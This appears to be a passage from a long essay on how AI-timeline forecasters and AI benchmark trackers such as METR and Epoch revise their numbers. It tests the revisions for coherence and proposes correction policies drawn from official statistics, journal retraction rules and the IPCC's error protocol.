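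Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecaster's probability moves with how much their uncertainty falls. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at certainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a coherent forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This follows from the martingale rule, because both equal the expected value of tomorrow's p² minus today's p².

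A forecaster who goes from 50% to 70%, 40%, 65%, 45% and then 60% is probably overreacting. The squared changes add up to 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.255, while uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. For a coherent forecaster who starts at 50% and ends up certain, the squared changes add up to 0.25 on average over the whole life of the question. This forecaster has already moved that much and is still almost as uncertain as at the start.

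Uncertainty can also rise for good reasons. When a reader asked whether a year of new data should narrow the forecast for automated coding, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up". But if automated coding seems further off than before, the forecast may widen because the probability spreads over more years.

A single large revision can also be evidence that a forecaster is at fault. If a coherent forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, the chance that they will ever raise it to 50% is at most one in 50. If it happened more often, the average of their later probabilities would be above 1%. In general, the limit is the earlier probability divided by the later one.

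The other two tests are unlikely to detect a fault in one person from a few revisions. In the example of the slipping date, the coherent forecaster's total movement is 0.05 if five years pass without the event and 0.79 if it happens in the fifth year. Nordhaus's test requires about 85 pairs of successive revisions to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and someone who revises every quarter would take 21 years to produce them.

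Pooling many forecasters helps less than their number suggests, because they all react to the same events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting), AI experts and the general public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. The thousands of people who underestimated progress may all have been wrong because of a single surprise.

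### Kokotajlo and Lifland since 2018

The AI Futures Project's January clarification listed Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI over several years. The April 2026 row below subtracts the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | unknown |
| 2020 | 2050 (inferred), then 2030 | unknown |
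| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 by December | 2050 |
| 2024 | 2027 | 2038, 2035, then 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Both forecasters moved their dates earlier for years, then later in 2025, then earlier again in 2026. In August and November, they also moved their forecasts for related milestones earlier. The April update was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and their revisions have gone in both directions.

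But Kokotajlo's and Lifland's revisions come in streaks. Counting August and November, someone who always bet that Kokotajlo's next revision would go the same way as his last would have won eight bets out of ten. The same strategy would have won seven out of nine on Lifland. Coin flips would do at least that well about 5% and 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the forecasters were slow to absorb new information. Kokotajlo's last three revisions of 2025 and early 2026 also look like one gradual shift, and counting them as one leaves six wins out of eight, which coin flips would at least match 14% of the time. The two records aren't independent either, since Kokotajlo gave an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic as the main reason for his February 2025 revision.

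The table also makes the early changes look larger than they were. Lifland inferred the dates of 2070 and 2050 from Kokotajlo's answers on the forecasting site Metaculus, where Kokotajlo had given human-level machine intelligence a 30% chance by 2040 and later 40%. Because the forecast was so spread out, a change of ten percentage points moved the inferred median by 20 years. The 2030 date was also for a different event, a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

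Lifland's stated reasons are better evidence of whether he was at fault than the streaks of revisions are. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought AI safety tended to attract people who believed in them. In July 2022 he said he had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests, MATH and MMLU, and moved his median ten years earlier. He attributes part of a mid-2024 revision to spending time around people with shorter timelines. If those people had good arguments, he could have found most of the arguments earlier. Few forecasters publish enough of their reasoning for anyone to notice this kind of thing.

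The reversal of 2025 went well beyond these two. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes short timelines sweeping the AI world after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and then forecasts swinging back to later dates than before. Overreaction can produce a swing like this, which moves forecasts back and forth without reducing uncertainty. But so could encouraging results followed by disappointing ones, and a single swing isn't enough to tell which happened.

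November's surprise is harder to attribute to chance. The most aggressive model of Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance to the speedup that METR's report implied. If the forecasters now consider that speedup at least 50% likely, they have made a revision that a coherent forecaster starting below 4% would make at most 8% of the time. However, the 4% came from the model, and the forecasters themselves may have thought the speedup more likely. They had also made many other predictions, any of which could have produced a similar surprise.

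### The crowd on Metaculus

Metaculus combines the forecasts of everyone who answers a question. According to Todd's 2025 review for 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus median in 2020 put general AI about 50 years away. By December 2024, the combined forecast gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. In July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed a median of October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters. It showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has an easier definition.

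The median could have moved from 2031 to 2032 mostly because time passed without general AI arriving, rather than because forecasters lost confidence. Suppose the crowd of December 2024 gave a 12% chance that general AI would arrive before July 2026. When it didn't, the median should have moved to the date at which the old forecast reached 56%, halfway between 12% and 100%. The probability in the old forecast rose by about six percentage points a year around that time, so the median should have slipped by about a year.

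The Metaculus median fell by about 40 years between 2020 and 2024, with revisions mostly in one direction. This could be because progress was unexpectedly fast or because the crowd absorbed news slowly. A crowd can absorb news slowly even if all its members are coherent. People who don't return to the site leave old forecasts behind, so the median keeps drifting as others update one by one. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

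### Cotra's 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra's 14 January forecast, a median of 24 hours by the end of 2026, is easier to judge because it has a deadline. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called it much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Her main evidence was that, of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time.

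Her January range was too narrow for the evidence she already had. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because recent growth might be faster. But the doubling time since 2024 on the task suite then in use was 109 days. Extending that trend from Opus 4.5 gives about 62 hours by the end of the year, well above her 80th percentile of 40. A forecaster who gave the faster trend an even chance of continuing would have needed a much higher 80th percentile.

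The size of the revision supports the same conclusion. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve on the chart's logarithmic scale, her January forecast gave about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. Seven weeks later she thought it more likely than not. A coherent forecaster who starts at 1% would later go above 50% at most once in 50 times. If her actual probability in January was 5%, because she expected occasional extreme results, the limit is one in ten.

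If the work week that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra in November means 40 hours, it is fewer doublings from her January median than from her March guess. But Astra came out in September, and at the reported 3.6-month doubling time, the horizon would reach about 85 hours by 31 December. She was therefore probably right to revise upward, and 100 hours may turn out slightly too high, but these figures are too rough to settle the forecast.

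She doesn't always err in one direction, though the "again" in her title might suggest it. When she scored her predictions for 2025, she found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

Cotra hardly changed her forecast of a different event. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but in March she again thought it was about right. If the chance per month was constant and there was no news, her forecast should have fallen to about 8.6% by then because less of the year was left, so keeping it at 10% was a small update towards faster progress.

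### Was METR's report predictable?

A coherent forecaster makes a major update whenever the news is surprising enough, so a major update doesn't by itself show an earlier mistake. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), thezvi argues that anyone who made a major update on METR's Anthropic report had previously made a mistake. This is wrong as a general claim, but a better version of the argument is that this particular news was predictable. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi asked, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?"

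The martingale rule tests for this by checking whether a forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Suppose that in October a forecaster thought there was an 80% chance that the report would show a large speedup. If it did, they would put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at 60%, and if it didn't, at 20%. Their probability in October should already have been 52% (80% of 60% plus 20% of 20%). If they were publicly saying 30%, their forecast didn't fully account for a result they already expected.

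Forecasters already had evidence they could use. thezvi notes that about six weeks before the report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic's safety report on the model) had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. But Anthropic had an interest in its figures, and METR's 2025 trial had found that AI tools slowed developers down, so a forecaster who thought an outside check might well contradict the company could reasonably wait for it.

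Forecasters could make this kind of dispute much easier to settle by publishing conditional forecasts before a major report, saying what they will believe if the result is high and if it is low. Readers could then check a single revision for coherence without waiting decades for a long enough record.

### Incentives against revising

A forecaster who revises often can look unsteady, even if every revision is justified. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017) reports an experiment in which people valued consistency in others, which led participants to behave more consistently. AI forecasters have another reason to hold back revisions, because they saw newspapers treat January's revision as the postponement of doomsday.

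Forecasters can smooth their revisions to avoid looking erratic. Suppose a forecaster's actual estimate jumps from 20% to 60% in one month, but they publish 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% over four months. The first three published numbers are lower than the forecaster believes, so they mislead anyone who relies on them. Smoothing produces the runs of same-direction revisions that Nordhaus's test detects.

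Slow revisions don't prove that a forecaster is protecting their reputation, though. In *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (1996), Ehrbeck and Waldmann tested whether weaker forecasters hold back revisions to imitate the best ones, who revise less because they know more at the start. They found that interest rate forecasts were instead biased in directions typical of inaccurate forecasters, which fits ordinary misjudgment better than strategy.

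The best evidence on updating comes from a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament with over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. The least skilled tended to confirm their first judgment or make rare, large revisions.

People who made small updates were more accurate because their initial forecasts were better, which left them less to correct, so their results don't show that shrinking one's updates improves accuracy. A forecaster who smooths revisions also makes frequent, small updates, but they keep going in the same direction. Most of the tournament's questions had answers within months, so its forecasters got regular feedback that someone predicting AGI doesn't get.

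A fixed schedule removes some of the pressure to hold back, because a forecaster who reports every quarter doesn't have to decide whether a change is worth the embarrassment. Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively adopted a quarterly schedule in April. Their next update was late, coming out in mid-August, partly because they were rushing to finish a new scenario. Keeping to the schedule matters most when the forecast hasn't changed, because readers can see from a dated "no change" that the forecaster has looked at the evidence and stands by the old number.

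## Which rules from other fields would suit AI tracking?

Government statisticians, journal editors and climate scientists have had to change well-known numbers in public, and they now have written rules for doing it. Many of these rules would suit AI trackers, but others assume a large staff, open data or a subject that changes slowly.

### Official statistics

The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) binds the government bodies that produce official figures, and other organisations can choose to adopt its principles. Producers must publish a calendar of releases 12 months ahead and, where possible, give the exact date four weeks ahead. They must warn users before changing a method, explain how much the change matters and, where possible, recalculate earlier figures using the new method. They must make revisions and corrections as soon as possible,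 under a published policy, and state the nature and scale of each change.

Departments then write their own policies. The *Revisions and Corrections Policy* (2026) of DCMS, the UK's culture department, distinguishes scheduled revisions, which come from new data or better methods, from corrections of errors. The *Corrections and revisions policy for official statistics*, which applies to England, treats fixing an error in methods or data as a correction. Fixing METR's mistaken penalty on steep curves would therefore count as a correction under that policy.

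Eurostat classes error corrections as "non-scheduled" revisions and explains that the term refers to a revision's timing, not its cause. An AI tracker needs to report both the timing and the cause. For example, Epoch AI's new version of FrontierMath in June 2026 corrected mistakes, but Epoch had announced it a month earlier, so calling it only a "scheduled revision" would have hidden the errors.

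Statisticians also make changes of method in batches. CMFB (2007), a set of guidelines from a European committee on monetary and financial statistics, describes major revisions every five to ten years that combine several changes and apply them to earlier figures as well. Users then deal with one break in the series instead of several.

Under the European code of practice, as quoted by Ireland's statistics office (CSO), statistics offices should also analyse their revisions regularly. Analysts usually calculate two averages. The mean revision shows whether first estimates tend to be too high or too low, and the mean absolute revision, which leaves out direction, shows how far they typically move.

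METR could publish its average revision both with and without direction. When it changed its task suite in January 2026, the 50% time horizons of seven models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, moved up or down by a factor of about 1.4 on average. With direction included, the average was a fall of only 4%, because two versions of GPT-4 dropped a lot and the five newer models rose. A reader who saw only the 4% would think the series had barely changed, so METR should give separate averages for weak and strong models.

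### When journals correct, warn or retract

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, updated its *Retraction guidelines* in September 2025. They reserve retraction for articles so flawed that readers cannot rely on their findings, whether the cause is misconduct or an honest mistake. Retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors. The 2019 version had already listed miscalculation as a possible ground. Journals publish a correction for smaller errors that don't change an article's conclusions.

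An expression of concern is a notice that an article may be unreliable. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* says editors should publish one when they have concerns credible enough to warn readers about but can't yet decide whether to correct or retract the article, or when an investigation will take several months. The editor may later correct the article, retract it, find that it needs no change, or report that the concerns could not be resolved.

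Epoch's interim notice about FrontierMath in May was in effect an expression of concern. It would have been more useful in one respect if it had followed COPE's guidelines, under which a journal attaches the warning to the article itself. Epoch left its old scores without advice on how to read them.

According to an ethics manager's summary of the retraction criteria in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, an editor may have to retract a review whose conclusions rely on studies that have since been corrected or retracted. AI forecasts that use METR's time horizon estimates similarly rely on figures that may later be corrected, but rerunning the forecast is usually enough.

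Retracted papers normally stay online with a clear label, because later papers cite them and readers need to see what those papers relied on. For corrections, the ICMJE, a committee of medical journal editors, asks journals in *Corrections and Version Control* to publish a notice detailing the changes, post a new version with the dates of the changes, and archive every earlier version. METR's chart has no such archive of the values METR replaced in March.

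COPE's rules are weakest on speed. They tell editors to act "as soon as possible" but set no deadline. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the time needed to reach a decision varies too widely. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many faulty papers, replied that the notice should follow within a few weeks of an editor's decision to retract, but can currently take many months.

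Journals also often fail to act at all, so a written policy evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* identified 243 problematic articles about a type of brain hemorrhage. By the end of July 2025, journals had corrected 55, retracted 19, published expressions of concern about seven and marked five as under investigation, together about 35% of the total. One journal replaced an image without a notice and added one only months later, after the researchers complained.

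### The IPCC's error protocol

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, said that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date came from a campaign group's report based on a magazine article, and glaciers of that size could not melt so fast. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, but it had no agreed procedure for handling errors. Its chair proposed one that October in IPCC (2010), and the panel adopted it the following May.

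The IPCC (2011) protocol applies only to errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time, not to new knowledge or interpretations. This is a good test for AI trackers too. METR could have noticed the penalty in its code before publishing, so the March change was an erratum. But it couldn't have used results from tasks it hadn't yet built, so most of the January change was a re-estimation. In 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later because of both a faulty model and new evidence, and the test would have required them to separate the two.

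Anyone can report an error. IPCC's *Errata* page asks for the publication, page and line, and the protocol then works as follows:

1. The IPCC's secretariat logs the claim and tells the person who sent it what will happen next.
2. The current leaders of the relevant working group decide whether the claim needs action, and consult the chapter's lead authors if it might.
3. If the authors agree that there is an error, they draft an erratum. If they lack the expertise, a review team with at least two outside experts has two months to propose one.
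4. If the authors disagree, the leaders appoint a small review group within two months, and it reports within another two.
5. If the dispute continues, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three independent experts within two months, and they have two months to respond.
6. If even that fails, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", which describes the claim and explains that the dispute is unresolved.

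The authors may therefore not start drafting a correction to a disputed claim for eight months. If AI time horizons double about every four months, they would quadruple in that time. An AI tracker could keep the IPCC's sequence of steps but would need to allow days where the IPCC allows months.

Before posting an erratum, the working group's leaders must also check whether it affects the summary for policymakers or any other report that repeats the claim. A similar check would have helped METR, whose FAQ still gave an old time horizon for GPT-5 long after the chart had changed.

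According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), the panel's error protocol lets it post a short explanation with an erratum but doesn't require one. For an AI tracker the explanation should be compulsory, because without it readers can't tell whether a number changed because of a correction or because AI changed.

### The US payroll revisions of 2025

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figures for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000. Hours later, President Trump fired the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

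The bureau had followed its normal procedure. It publishes three monthly estimates of each month's job growth because many employers answer its survey late, and once a year it adjusts the series to match tax records. Its website lists the size of past monthly revisions back to 1979. In its August release, the bureau described the May and June revisions as larger than normal. Since 2003, the change from the first estimate to the third has averaged roughly 50,000 jobs in either direction.

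The job revisions looked so large partly because the headline number is the change in employment, not the total. The 258,000 jobs were less than 0.2% of total employment, about 160 million, but 89% of the growth previously reported for the two months. AI trackers have the same problem when people quote recent growth. METR's correction in March cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 17% but lengthened the doubling time since Claude Opus 4.5 by a quarter. A correction notice should therefore give the effect on any growth rate people are quoting, even if the change in level looks minor.

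The bureau's openness helped outsiders judge the accusation. Economists could point to the published schedule and the record of earlier revisions, and William Beach, McEntarfer's predecessor and a Trump appointee, called her dismissal groundless. But this didn't save her job, because the president could remove her whether or not the accusation was true.

The procedures protected the statistics better than they protected her. On 9 September the bureau announced, on schedule, a preliminary estimate that it had overcounted jobs in March 2025 by 911,000, which took some courage after what had happened in August.

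An AI tracker shouldn't expect more protection than the bureau got. A company that dislikes a revision can refuse METR early access to its next model, and a donor can stop paying. A published procedure can't prevent either, but it would make it easier to check a claim that METR had altered a number to suit someone.

The bureau could have explained these unusually large revisions better. It gave the same general reasons as in other months, that more employers had replied and that it had recalculated its seasonal adjustments. A reader who suspected manipulation needed to know which industries' late replies had changed the total.

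### What AI trackers already have

AI trackers have adopted many of these practices, though unevenly:

| | METR's chart | Epoch's FrontierMath | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of changes | Dated list of updates | Dated changelog | Dated notes on some pages |
| Old versions | First task suite kept, but not the values before the March correction | Kept, with no warning about the errors | Old forecasts kept, some with links to newer ones |
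| What outsiders can check | Analysis code and raw data | 12 public problems | Code of the 2025 model |
| Advance dates | None for the next update | Promised new scores in May without a date | Quarterly, tentatively |

The AI Futures Project also pays a bounty to people who find mistakes, which the IPCC's protocol does not offer. COPE's new guidelines only suggest that a retraction notice could name the person who raised the concern, with their permission.

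METR's list of updates omits the January 2026 change of task suite. The list has 17 entries between March 2025 and May 2026, 15 of which add models. The page describes both suites and links to the announcement, but someone reading only the list would think that METR had revised its numbers once, in March.

As of 2 September, the page also had no date for the next update, no rule for when a change needs a notice and no table of past revisions. METR promises only to update it "periodically". Epoch may have a gap too, since Our World in Data was still describing the old version of FrontierMath two months after Epoch replaced it. Either Epoch hadn't told the site's editors or they hadn't acted.

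### Which rules transfer

Advance notice suits changes of method but not new measurements. METR can't publish a 12-month calendar of time horizons, because AI companies decide when to release their models and a measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks. But METR decides when to introduce a new task suite, so it could announce the date four weeks ahead and list the models it plans to re-run. That would also give forecasting sites time to choose which suite their questions use.

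A tracker should also introduce its changes of method together, though it should not wait as long as the five to ten years in the European guidelines, and it should never delay corrections to do so. For example, Barry found that a shared slope predicts results better than separate ones. METR could have published the shared slope as an alternative at first, then adopted it along with a new suite, so that readers faced only one break in the series.

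AI trackers also shouldn't wait for the next release to correct small errors. The UK government's *Statement on revision policy* allows a minor error to stay until then if the headline figures are still correct within reasonable rounding. This works for a department that publishes every quarter. METR added nothing to its list between 8 May and 2 September, so under this rule a small error found on 9 May would have stayed on the chart for almost four months.

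Under the same policy, a revision is "substantial" if it falls outside the usual range for that statistic. That threshold wouldn't work for METR, because the March correction would have counted as ordinary. It changed Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of 1.2, less than the average factor of 1.4 in January. A series with a short, volatile history needs a threshold based on the precision with which people quote its figures.

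In the UK code, a chief statistician or head of profession approves major revisions. Small teams can use a simpler version of this rule. METR, which has about 30 people, could name one person to approve every correction and another to handle reports of errors. For a serious dispute, it could ask two outsiders to answer within a week. If they can't agree, publishing a notice that the number is disputed is better than publishing nothing.

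COPE leaves retraction decisions to the editor, not the publisher, unless the editor has a conflict of interest. Epoch needs a similar rule because OpenAI supported FrontierMath and competes on it. Epoch should make all decisions about correcting the test, and each notice should state whether any AI company saw the new scores early or asked for changes. The UK code similarly requires producers to keep a list of everyone who has access to figures before they are final.

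Secret tests are the hardest case because Epoch can't publish a corrected problem without letting future models train on it. Statistical offices also hold confidential data, and they publish their methods and totals instead. Epoch could report how many errors came from wrong answers, faulty wording or faulty graders, and how much each kind changed the main models' scores. It could also let two outside mathematicians check a random sample of the corrections under a confidentiality agreement.

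Cryptographic hashes could also prove that a secret test hasn't changed without notice. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. Epoch could publish a hash for each problem and answer at launch, then show the file to a reviewer if a dispute arose. Each file would first need a long random string added to it, because many of the answers are single numbers that someone could otherwise guess and check against the hash. The hash would prove what the stored answer had been, but not that it was correct.

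Under the UK code, producers should also monitor how people use their statistics and challenge notable misuse. A small team can't follow up with every newspaper, but it can keep a list of the sites and forecasters that regularly reuse its data and email them about each correction. The emails would take a few minutes and might have prevented the outdated description at Our World in Data.

One commenter at Retraction Watch complained that journals hide behind COPE's guidelines instead of treating them as best practice. An AI tracker could similarly adopt a long policy and cite it to justify a delay. A half-page policy with deadlines would be safer and take less time to write than many of METR's published analyses.

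### A sample notice

Suppose a tracker discovers that it overstated its newest model's horizon. All the names and numbers in this notice are invented:

> **Correction, 3 March.** The 50% time horizon of Example-3 is 8 hours (95% interval 3.5 to 23), not the 10 hours (4.5 to 29) we published on 20 February. Our code had counted some timed-out runs as successes. We ran no new tests. No other model's horizon changed, and Example-3 still ranks first. The doubling time since Example-2, released four months earlier, is 4 months, not 3, and over the whole series it is 4.8 months, not 4.6. We have corrected the chart, the data file and our February post. The old values remain online, marked as superseded. Dana Reyes reported the mistake on 27 February. We ask anyone who has quoted the 10-hour figure to replace it.

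The tracker should put the first sentence on the chart, next to the model, and leave it there as long as people are likely to remember the old number. For a model that leads the chart, that probably means until a newer model replaces it.

This notice can be short because the tracker already knows the cause and has recalculated everything. If that work takes more than a few days, the tracker should first publish a warning with the likely direction of the error and a date for the next report.

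### When a silent fix is acceptable

Medr funds and regulates tertiary education in Wales. Its *Revisions and corrections to statistics policy* (2024) allows staff to fix minor errors, such as typos, without telling anyone, provided the errors don't affect the statistics or their interpretation.

AI trackers could use a slightly stricter version of this rule, allowing a silent fix only if it leaves every published number, range, date, label and definition unchanged, both on the page and in the data file. This would cover fixing a broken link or a misspelled name in a paragraph. Correcting a misspelled model name in the data file would need a notice, because someone's program may look the model up by the misspelled name.

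Every other change should get a dated line in the changelog, even if it moves a horizon by only a minute. A change that small doesn't need an email or a label on the chart, but someone who downloads the data on Monday and again on Friday and gets different numbers should be able to find out why.
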